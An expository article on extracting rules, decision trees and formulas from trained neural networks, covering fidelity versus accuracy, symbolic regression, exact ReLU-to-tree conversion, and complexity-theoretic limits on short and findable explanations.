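# Extracting Simple Models and Laws from Trained Neural Networks

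## What it means to extract a simpler model from a neural network

Extracting a simple model from a trained neural network means building a short formula, a list of rules, a decision tree or a small program that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the network. Researchers call the result a surrogate, a mimic or an extracted model. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) mentions two motives for extracting such models. Doctors want to know how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before they trust it, and scientists hope that a readable model will show them unnoticed relationships in their data. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the work to 1988, when Gallant published a routine for turning a simple network into logical rules. Through the 1990s, the work was called rule extraction.

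### A function with many fitted numbers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers x, for example a patient's measurements, and returns an answer, for example a diagnosis. It computes the answer through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The whole network is therefore one function f(x, W), where W is the set of all the weights. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) describe training as adjusting W to minimise the total error between f(x, W) and the known answers y for a set of examples, sometimes with a penalty on the weights added to the error. Training sets the weights without anyone choosing them individually or needing to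 know what each one stands for.

Other designs connect the neurons differently. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step, carrying an internal state from each step to the next. A graph network works on objects and the links between them, such as particles that attract each other. One small network computes a "message" for every linked pair, and another uses the sum of the messages reaching an object to predict something about it. A transformer, the design behind large language models, takes in a whole stretch of text. At each layer, it computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions for every position in the text.

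Anyone can read a very small network directly. Craven gives an example with five yes-or-no inputs and a single output unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the constant is −9, and the output is yes when the constant plus the weights of the inputs that are on is above zero. Three rules describe the network exactly. The output is yes if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, if 1 and 2 are on and 5 is off, or if 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off. The second rule works because 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and turning on input 3 or 4 cannot lower the total, since neither has a negative weight. It fails without the condition on input 5, because the total is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 when input 5 is on and input 3 is off. Of the 32 possible input combinations, eight produce a yes, and the rules cover exactly those eight.

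In principle, every network with a finite list of possible inputs and answers has an exact rule set like this, but the size of real networks makes it impractical. Networks in 1996 already had hundreds or thousands of weights, and a language model with a billion now counts as small. Craven also points out that the effect of one input can depend on the values of others. Hidden neurons are no easier to interpret, because a single meaningful feature is often spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features.

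Algorithms can fit a decision tree or a formula directly to data. Craven's reason for training a network first is its inductive bias, meaning whatever in a method's design or training leads it to some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. On some problems, a network's bias suits the data better than a tree-fitting algorithm's, and the network predicts better. Extraction then aims to put what the network learned into a form that people can read.

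### Extraction as an optimisation

Written out, the task looks a lot like training, with the network's answers in the place of the right ones. Fix a class G of simple models, say all decision trees, and look for the model g in G that minimises

E[ L( f(x), g(x) ) ] + λ · Ω(g)

L measures the disagreement between the network and the extracted model g on one input, E averages it over a distribution of inputs, Ω(g) is the complexity of g, and λ sets the weight on complexity. The formula does not include the true answer y. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) both state the goal in roughly this way.

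An extracted model's fidelity to the network depends on the inputs used to measure it. For example, the model can match the network on patients like those in the training data but differ from it on out-of-distribution patients. A stricter requirement is that g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain, where g is the extracted model and f is the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a scale from agreement on a finite sample to this requirement, with partial guarantees in between.

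Complexity means size in a stated language, such as the number of leaves in a tree, nodes in a formula, or lines in a program. The choice of language matters because a cosine takes one symbol in a language that includes cosines but a long sum of powers in one that does not. Theorists often use programs as the language and call the length of the shortest program that produces an object that object's Kolmogorov complexity.

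No single value of λ is right, so many methods return a range of models, called the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model is both simpler and closer to the target. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) repeats a warning by Gilpin and colleagues against judging an extraction method by a single point on this trade-off. The paper is about collections of decision trees, but the warning applies equally to networks. For example, 95 percent fidelity means little unless we know whether the extracted tree has ten leaves or ten thousand.

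### Fidelity, accuracy and what they are for

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) set out the criteria that the field still uses to grade extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the rules give the true answer, and fidelity is the share on which they give the network's answer. When the answers are numbers, a measure of closeness such as the mean squared error replaces the share. Rules are consistent if those extracted from separate training runs classify the test cases the same way. In practice, researchers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which does not directly measure whether a person understood them.

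People easily confuse fidelity, which is how often the extracted model agrees with the network, with accuracy, which is how often it is right. Suppose the network is right on eight of ten yes-or-no cases, and the extracted model agrees with it on nine. The extracted model is then right on seven cases if the network was right on the one where they disagree, and on nine if the network was wrong there.

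| Where the one disagreement falls | On the network's 8 right answers | On its 2 wrong answers | Extracted model is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a case the network got right | agrees on 7, errs on 1 | copies both errors | 7 |
| On a case the network got wrong | agrees on all 8 | copies 1 error, corrects 1 | 9 |

Fidelity is 90 percent in both cases. The extracted model's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree, here ten percentage points in either direction. With more than two possible answers, some disagreements may not affect accuracy, because the network and the extracted model can give different wrong answers. An extracted model with perfect fidelity has the same accuracy as the network and makes the same mistakes.

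Zhou called this conflict between matching the network (fidelity) and predicting new cases correctly (accuracy) the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and attributed it to a confusion of two goals. One goal is to get an accurate, readable predictor, in which case fidelity doesn't matter because the network was only a tool for producing it. The other is to understand how the network works, and that requires fidelity, not accuracy. Zhou cites six papers in which extracted rules did better on new cases than their networks. Those rules meet the first goal but fail the second, because they no longer describe the network, and a table with a single "quality" column would hide the difference.

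High test accuracy may not be enough to show that either goal has been met. A law of the world has to hold for inputs unlike any in the data, so accuracy on a test set is weaker evidence for a law than it may seem. Researchers therefore like to try their methods on cases with a known answer, such as Newton's law of gravitation. A simple model can also give the same answers as the network for different reasons. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement in the answers, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the models arrive at them. Researchers usually test internal fidelity by ranking the inputs by their importance in each model and comparing the rankings. This test seems crude, because the rankings could be identical even if the two models combine the inputs in quite different ways.

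### Where to look, and how far inside

An extracted model can be global, covering the network's whole domain, or local, covering only the neighbourhood of a single input, such as one patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. LIME minimises the same kind of sum as above but gives more weight to disagreement near the chosen input, and the simple model it fits is usually linear. Local models are easier to get right, because even a highly nonlinear function is roughly linear over a small region, but they don't support conclusions about inputs further away. Global models can smooth away regimes in which the network behaves differently, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference*.

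Extraction methods also differ in how much access they need to the network. Black-box extraction uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. In the simplest version, described by Schaaf and colleagues, the training inputs are run through the trained network and a decision tree is fitted to the inputs and the resulting predictions. Each inner node of the tree tests one input variable, each leaf gives a prediction, and each path from root to leaf can be read as an if-then rule. The TREPAN algorithm in Craven's thesis also builds a tree from a network's outputs, but it generates additional inputs to query.

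White-box extraction also uses the weights and the internal activity. The classic version writes rules for each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed it, then chains the rules together, which requires treating every neuron as either on or off. Craven calls this approach "local", an older usage unrelated to LIME's. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* instead uses the weights to check a proposed rule, by working out the range of activity each neuron can have when the rule's conditions hold. If the range at the output leaves only one possible answer, the rule is valid. The method can miss valid rules because it treats the neurons in a layer as independent.

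### How symbolic regression works

The standard tool for extracting a formula is symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits given inputs and outputs. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, stores each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for x₀ · x₀ + cos(x₃), the top node is the plus sign. One branch holds a multiplication sign with two x₀ leaves, and the other holds a cosine with the leaf x₃. The formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, which is 6 here.

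The search imitates breeding. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise the cycle, and PySR's *API Reference* supplies the default numbers:

1. Start with separate populations of formulas, by default 31 populations of 27.
2. Draw a few formulas at random from a population (15 by default) and compare them on a mixture of error and complexity. The best one nearly always wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node; *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a physics paper, illustrates it with a plus that becomes a minus. A crossover swaps branches between two formulas.
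4. After a round of this, simplify (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune the constants numerically.
5. Let some formulas migrate between populations, and update the list of the best formula found at each complexity.

That list is the Pareto front, or as much of it as the search has found. An example from PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the front page of the documentation, shows what one looks like. No network is involved. The data are 100 points with five inputs each, and the outputs come from the formula 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The search returned six candidates (the loss is the mean squared error):

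| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.432 | 1 | 42.354 | 0 |
| x₀ · x₀ | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| x₀ · x₀ − 0.281 | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| x₀ · x₀ + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| x₀ · x₀ + 2.457 cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| 2.538 (cos(x₃) − 0.197) + x₀ · x₀ | 10 | 0.000 | infinite |

The last line is the true formula in a slightly different arrangement, since 2.538 × 0.197 is 0.5. The score measures how much each extra node buys:

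score = − ln( loss / previous loss ) / ( complexity − previous complexity )

For x₀ · x₀ this gives ln(42.354 / 3.437) / 2 = 1.256. By default, PySR picks the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. If a little noise in the data had left the true formula with a loss somewhat above 0.02, x₀ · x₀ would have the highest score in the table even though it lacks the cosine, and only the 1.5 limit would keep PySR from picking it. "The formula that symbolic regression found" therefore depends partly on a selection rule, which is a good reason to look at the rest of the front.

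Symbolic distillation applies the same search to a network. Tan and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of a network, or of one of its parts, and run PySR on them to find a separate formula for each output number. They can then replace the part with the chosen formula and continue training the rest. They also argue that using a network can make the search easier. Suppose the true relationship is one function applied to a sum of values of another, and the search has to consider N candidates for each. Searching the raw data means trying the candidates in pairs, N² in all. If a graph network learns the two functions in separate parts, each function can be searched for separately, which takes 2N candidates in all. For N = 1,000, that is 2,000 candidates instead of a million pairs. This only works if each part does learn one of the functions, and Tan and colleagues warn that without a suitable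 inductive bias a network may spread fragments of one function over several parts.

### Two obstacles

The first difficulty is loss of accuracy. A short model usually cannot match the network's output on every input, and it predicts worse unless the two happen to differ where the network is wrong. A longer model comes closer to the network's accuracy but is harder to read, and readability was the reason for extracting it.

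Extraction can also be intractable because there are too many candidate models to search. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 3ⁿ possible rules such as "A and B and not C", because each input can appear in a rule as on, appear as off, or be left out. That makes 243 rules for the five-input network above and about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs. The number of candidate formulas also explodes as variables are added. Early rule extractors capped the number of conditions in a rule, which keeps the search feasible but can miss any longer rule and so make the extracted model less faithful to the network. When an extraction fails, it is therefore often unclear whether no short model exists or the search missed it.

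## Mathematical results on whether a short description exists

### Exact conversion to a tree

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off for a given network input. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear formula in its inputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has a decision tree that gives exactly the same output on every input.

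The tree goes through the units one at a time, starting with the first layer, and tests whether each unit's weighted sum is positive. Each branch fixes the answers for the units already tested, so the input to a second-layer unit is again a linear formula in the original inputs, and the tree can test its sign too. Each leaf holds the linear formula that applies when all the answers on its path are true. The tests combine several inputs, as in "is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 above zero?", which makes them harder to read than the one-variable tests of an ordinary tree. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the same equivalence for networks with a single output and gives a procedure that builds the tree from the weights. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the claim to units of any kind. For smooth units, a finite tree cannot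 have linear leaves, because finitely many straight pieces cannot exactly reproduce a curve.

The tree can be enormous even when the function has a short description. A network with M units has up to 2^M on/off combinations, and some very simple networks use all of them. For example, a network with 20 inputs and 20 units can add up its positive inputs if each unit passes on a different input when that input is positive, and the output is the sum. Each of the 1,048,576 combinations of signs has its own linear formula, and a leaf can hold only one formula, so an exact tree with linear leaves needs at least that many leaves.

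*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* lists finding and storing all the pieces as a remaining challenge. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) built an exact converter and an approximate one that learns a tree from the last hidden layer and works back to the inputs. The exact converter preserved the network's behaviour better, but the approximate one produced the most compact trees.

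### Parity and the choice of language

Parity shows how much the size of a description depends on the language it is written in. For ten yes-or-no inputs, the answer is yes when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree tests one input at a time. If a path ends before testing all ten, flipping an untested input changes the right answer but leads to the same leaf, so exactly half of the cases that reach that leaf are odd. A tree that tests fewer than ten inputs on every path is therefore right on 512 of the 1,024 cases, however its leaves are labelled. An exact tree has to test all ten inputs on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves.

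Allowing some errors does not make the tree much smaller. A tree with m full-length paths is correct in a fraction 1/2 + m/2048 of cases, so it needs 922 such paths for 95 percent fidelity, compared with 1,024 for perfect fidelity.

A network with ten hidden units computes parity exactly. If s inputs are on, the hidden units receive s, s − 1, and so on down to s − 9, and the output unit sums their outputs with weights 1, −2, 2, −2, and so on. For s = 3 the output is 3 − 2·2 + 2·1 = 1, and for s = 4 it is 4 − 2·3 + 2·2 − 2·1 = 0.

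| Language | Size of an exact description of ten-input parity |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, one input per test | 1,024 leaves |
| If-then rules for the odd cases | 512 rules with ten conditions each |
| Formula (1 − cos(πs))/2, with s written out as a sum | 26 nodes |
| Decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin | 19 tests |
| Decision tree with tests such as "is s at least 6?" | 11 leaves |
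| ReLU network with one hidden layer | 10 hidden units |
| English | "the sum is odd" |

The diagram is small because it only needs to record whether the count is odd or even after each input. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves that a diagram with D levels and about n/D nodes per level has an equivalent neural network with D + 1 layers and a number of nodes proportional to n.

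A large extracted tree is weak evidence that a network does something complicated. The tree for parity doubles in size with every added input, while the network gains one hidden unit and an English description of parity stays the same. Switching between general programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter, because any of these languages can run an interpreter for any other. This limit doesn't apply to trees and rule lists, because they are not general programming languages.

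### Three cases for shallow trees

For functions other than parity, a tree that is only nearly right might be far smaller than an exact one. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out when that can happen. They take a yes-or-no function, such as a network classifier, and a collection of simple tests. They measure a tree's size by its depth, meaning the largest number of tests on any path, and its error by how often it disagrees with the function under some distribution of inputs. The collection of tests must not be too rich. In technical terms it has finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many points the tests can divide up in every possible way. Exactly one of three things is then true:

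1. Under some distribution of inputs, trees built from these tests cannot get arbitrarily close to the function.
2. Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no bound on the depth in terms of the accuracy holds for all distributions.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

Their illustration is a disk of radius 1, where the function is whether a point lies inside. If the tests can only compare the horizontal coordinate with a threshold, the centre of the disk and a point far above it always fall in the same leaf, so approximation fails. If the tests can use any straight line, polygons can approximate the disk, but the number of sides needed grows without limit as the inputs concentrate near its edge. The third case arises if no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk. If the ring extends to radius 1.1, the boundary of a regular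 octagon fits inside it, and the octagon classifies every point outside the ring correctly, however the inputs are distributed. If the ring extends only to 1.01, the polygon needs 23 sides.

No case lies between the second and the third. Bressan and colleagues prove that if tree depth can be bounded in terms of the required accuracy at all, it can be bounded by a constant. This is surprising because in statistical learning, the error can fall at different speeds as the training data grow, depending on the problem. One would expect tree depth to behave similarly, growing slowly with the required accuracy for some functions and quickly for others.

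The proof has two cases, depending on whether some depth d gives a small but fixed advantage over coin-tossing under every distribution. If it does, von Neumann's minimax theorem supplies a weighted mixture of depth-d trees that puts more than half its weight on the right answer for every input in a finite sample. A majority vote among a limited number of these trees is then right on the whole sample. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree. The number of trees in the vote depends on the advantage and on the tests but not on the accuracy or the distribution, so the same is true of the final tree's depth. If no depth gives such an advantage, each depth fails under some distribution, and a suitable mixture of these distributions rules out any proposed bound on the depth.

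A constant depth can still be large. Parity on ten inputs falls into the third case with a constant of ten, the depth of the full tree. Every ReLU classifier also falls into the third case if the tests can be any linear inequality, because the exact conversion gives a tree of fixed depth, though that tree may have thousands of levels. The constant limits only the depth, and the tree itself may have to change with the distribution and the accuracy.

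With one-variable tests, even the rule "x₁ is greater than x₂" falls into the second case. Take the points (k, k − ½) and (k, k + ½) for k from 1 to n, on either side of the diagonal. Each leaf covers a rectangle that contains almost equally many points from the two sides, so a tree with L leaves classifies at most a fraction 1/2 + L/(4n) of them correctly. For any fixed L, this bound approaches 1/2 as n grows. An ordinary tree extracted from a network that compares two inputs may therefore be large for this reason alone. Bressan and colleagues do not address how much computation it takes to find a good tree, even where a shallow one exists.

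### Programs as the language

Because the choice of general programming language matters so little, some theorists measure how complex a network is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that if an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the network's by more than a constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. The short proof follows almost directly from the definition. If the explanation agreed with the network on every input, its program would also compute the network, so the network's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's.

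The theorem also allows the disagreement to be negligible. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst error, but for a yes-or-no classifier the bound amounts to one wrong answer on one input. Suppose a function answers yes on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs out of 2¹⁰⁰ and no on all others. A program for it has to list the 1,000 exceptions, which takes roughly 90,000 bits. A program that always answers no takes a few bits and is wrong on fewer than one input in 10²⁷. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error. The theorem alone does not support this, since the error in this example is negligible by any ordinary standard.

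The theorem also does not imply that the network's weights are close in length to the shortest description. A network with a million weights that has learned parity computes the same function as the one with ten hidden units, and a one-line program can describe that function. The weights give only an upper limit on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method can calculate how far the actual complexity is below that limit.

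Rao has a stronger result for functions drawn at random. Nearly every yes-or-no function of n bits lacks even a rough short description, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. Any program shorter than about 0.18 · 2ⁿ bits disagrees with such a function on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for programs of almost 2ⁿ bits, but the counting in the proof works only up to the lower figure. For n = 20, the limit is about 189,000 bits. But training does not draw functions at random, and parity is one of the rare functions with a short program.

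Rao also argues that networks with many inputs are especially hard to explain. Rao describes a smooth function by cutting the input space into small cubes and recording one value for each. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of a tenth of the function's steepest slope, this takes about a trillion cubes. Some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions, though. Rao states a matching lower bound for every smooth function, but it fails for a constant function, which is smooth and can be described by a single number.

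Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the AI performs and how complicated its task is. For an input x and an output y, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI outputs y in response to x. The first term, the logarithm of the perplexity, is small when this probability is high. ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on x, meaning a text from which a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities to any precision. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

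The inequality holds because a program can use the explanation to calculate the AI's probabilities, and a standard code based on them can then specify y using about −log Q(y | x) further bits. Together these give a complete description of y, which cannot be shorter than the shortest program for y. Averaged over the inputs and correct outputs of a task, the inequality implies that an AI cannot perform well on a complex task and also have a short, completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

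This lower bound on the length of an explanation is weaker than it may seem. If the output is 1,000 characters long at 7 bits per character, a program can simply print it, so C(y | x) is at most about 7,000 bits. However large the AI is, the bound for an explanation of its behaviour on that input is never much more than the length of the output itself. On average, the bound is also never much more than the length of the shortest description of the true output probabilities, because that description would serve as the explanation for an AI that predicted perfectly.

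Randomness in the outputs therefore does not require a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang point out that if entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, replaces C(y | x), the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length. Entropy and C(y | x) differ greatly in their example, where the right output is always the same patternless string. The entropy is zero, but a faithful explanation of an AI that always outputs this string has to contain the string in some form.

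The same reasoning gives a stronger bound for a list of questions. Suppose an AI correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. All million answers can be worked out from the questions and a full explanation of the AI, so the explanation must be about a million bits long. The argument requires many such patternless facts. Suzuki and Wang treat the claim that real tasks are complex as a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm. They support it with the historical observation that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived.

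They also compare the size of networks with how much people can read. Someone reading day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of text, while a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight. The weights are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could read them. As with Rao's theorem, the comparison does not show that the shortest faithful explanation is nearly as long. The proof also covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not rule out a short extracted model with 99 percent fidelity.

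### Complexity that comes from the data

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to expect that trained networks hold many facts that follow no pattern. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. Most of the information in those weights comes from the world, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of the world cannot be compressed. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No short rule produces these facts, and people know similar things about thousands of other kinds of object.

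They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. For Go, nobody knows a short list of rules that plays well, and adding the remaining rules to any small set still improves play considerably. They also cite work on compressing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read the compressed versions.

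Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should look for compact descriptions in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and they give neuroscientists the same advice about brains. They reject the comparison with a gas, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of a huge number of atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

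Part of this argument can be proved. The training code, the data and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce a network, so its Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed their combined length by much. This is only an upper limit. For example, a network that has learned parity from a billion random examples has a one-line description, although its training data do not. Whether a network is as complex as its data depends on how much of that complexity the task requires it to keep.

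Go also differs from balloons because perfect play has low Kolmogorov complexity. A program that searches every possible continuation plays perfectly and fits on a page. It would take far too long to run to be useful, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Players lack a description that is both short and quick to apply. The argument from the data is therefore most convincing for factual knowledge. It leaves open whether a network also contains a compact procedure for using its facts, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a language for describing trained networks briefly. Knowing the architecture, objective and learning rule helps engineers build better networks but does not explain how a particular network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

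### Sparse AND-OR interactions

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, are much more optimistic. They claim that a few logical terms can express the inference of many kinds of network. For a given input, they choose about ten parts, such as words or image patches, and record one output score for every combination of masked parts. They write the score as a sum of weighted terms. An AND term adds its weight if every part in its set is visible, and an OR term adds its weight if at least one is.

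Suppose a network rates how positive a review is, and the chosen parts are the words "not" and "bad". The score is 0 with both words masked, −0.5 with only "not" visible, −2 with only "bad" visible, and 1 with both visible. The single words then get weights of −0.5 and −2, and the AND term for the pair gets 3.5, since −0.5 − 2 + 3.5 = 1. The same procedure works for any number of parts. It goes from smaller sets to larger ones and gives each set a weight equal to the score with only that set visible, minus the weights of all its smaller subsets.

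An exact fit always exists, because an input with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions and there are 1,024 AND terms, including a constant, to fit them with. The same is true of a table of random numbers, so the exact match is no evidence about how networks work. Adding the OR terms gives more weights than scores, so many different sets of weights fit perfectly. A perfect fit can also be long. When ten-input parity is written with AND terms alone, all 1,023 non-constant terms have non-zero weights, and the largest in magnitude is −512, for the set of all ten inputs.

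Zhang and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that few terms are enough to describe real networks. They tested image classifiers, language models with up to about 14 billion weights, and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. Out of 2,048 possible terms (1,024 for the shapes), the average number with a sizeable weight ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks. The 100 largest terms reproduced the scores on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The number of terms hardly depended on the size of the network. Parity shows that a small number of terms is not guaranteed, so the result is a finding about these networks and inputs.

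Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why the number of terms is small. Their proof assumes that the average score rises, and rises smoothly, as more parts become visible. Parity violates both conditions because its score jumps between 0 and 1 with each added input. Their upper limit on the number of terms also depends on how far positive and negative weights cancel, which they measured but did not derive. They regard a cancellation factor above 0.1 as large enough for a useful limit, and found one in 96.6 percent of the language-model samples and 86.9 percent of the image samples. The proof therefore explains the sparsity only where these measured conditions hold.

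Each set of terms describes only one score on the masked versions of one input, not the whole network. Some terms recur across inputs. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a dictionary of 100 common terms covered 83.0 percent of the sizeable terms found in individual photographs. For motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested which terms were not specific to one network by training a second network of the same design on the test data and looking for the same terms in it. By weight, over 70 percent of the single-part terms reappeared, but only 32.75 percent of the terms that combine six parts did.

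## Mathematical results on how hard a short description is to find

A network can have a short description that nobody can find in a reasonable time. For example, a one-line program describes any network that has learned parity, but someone given only a million weights still has to discover that program. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and researchers have applied it to several versions of this search.

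### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions grow much faster. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a computer can quickly check that one setting of 100 true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The results below assume, as most researchers do, that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

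The results also involve three related classes. coNP contains yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence, such as a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where checking even one choice can require a long search for counterexamples. #P contains counting problems, such as how many variable settings make a logical formula true.

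All these classes describe the worst case. NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every input, but an algorithm may still be fast on nearly all the inputs people have.

### Fitting a formula to data

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any formula built from a given list of operations and variables fits a set of data points within a given error. The proof is simple and works by turning unbounded subset sum, a known NP-complete problem, into a case of this one. Unbounded subset sum is the problem of deciding whether given whole numbers can add up to a target if each may be used any number of times. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can add up to 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not to 29.

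Suppose a symbolic regression problem has a single data point, with inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and output 29, and allows only addition. An exact formula exists only if the three numbers can add up to 29, so a fast algorithm for symbolic regression would also solve subset sum quickly. Allowing constants does not make the problem easier, because a second data point whose inputs and output are all zero forces the constant to be zero.

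This result is less relevant to extraction than it seems. The problem places no limit on the formula's length, so the difficulty doesn't come from requiring a short formula. The problem is also hard only when the target has many digits, because a table of reachable totals solves it quickly for small targets. Most importantly, someone extracting a formula from a network can choose the inputs. Setting x₁ to 1 and the others to 0 would reveal how often x₁ appears in the sum, and repeating this for each variable would give the whole formula in three queries. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) also finds the proof limited and offers another, based on a hard problem about connecting points in a directed graph.

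### A formal definition of extraction

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines extraction in a way that allows a comparison with learning from data. Fix a class F of networks and a class G of simple models. The algorithm receives a network f from F, including its weights, and some random inputs from a distribution D that it does not know. It has to output a model g from G such that

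Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

for a new input x drawn from D. In other words, the fidelity must be at least 1 − ε. The algorithm must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ for every network in F and every distribution. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, after PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct"), in which the algorithm sees only the random inputs and f's answers to them. Extraction is never harder than learning in this sense, because an extraction algorithm can compute the answers itself and then ignore the weights.

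A modest number of inputs is often enough. Boix-Adserà proves that if the two classes are countable and any fidelity can be reached given enough inputs, then a number of inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough, whatever the classes are. For 95 percent fidelity with 99 percent confidence, log(1/δ)/ε is about 92. If G has no faithful model, matching its best one can take many more inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough. These results ignore computing time.

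Learning a function from examples alone can take a very long time. If the answer depends on only five of 100 binary variables, researchers conjecture that learning the function from noisy examples takes roughly as long as trying all 75 million or so sets of five variables. Querying a network that has already learned the function is much faster. The search starts with two inputs for which the network gives different answers. Copying half of the differing values from one input into the other creates a third input. The network's answer for this third input must differ from its answer for at least one of the original two, and that pair differs in only about half as many variables. Repeating this step about seven times isolates one variable that matters. Finding all five and recording the answers for their 32 combinations takes on the order of a few hundred queries.

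Trees are harder to find, since finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. The fastest known approximate method takes about d^(log s) steps for d inputs and a tree of size s, and may return a tree much larger than the true one. With d = 100, s = 32 and a base-2 logarithm, that is about ten billion steps. The problem remains NP-hard for an algorithm that can query the network but not look inside it. If all inputs are equally likely, the best query method that Boix-Adserà cites runs in almost polynomial time.

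### Extracting a tree of depth two

Boix-Adserà reaches polynomial time by using the network's activations and making an assumption about them. The assumption is that, for every path that starts at the root of the tree, some weighted sum of all the neurons' activations on an input x equals 1 if x satisfies all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise. The weights must also be small. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of activations. There is a good deal of experimental evidence for that hypothesis.

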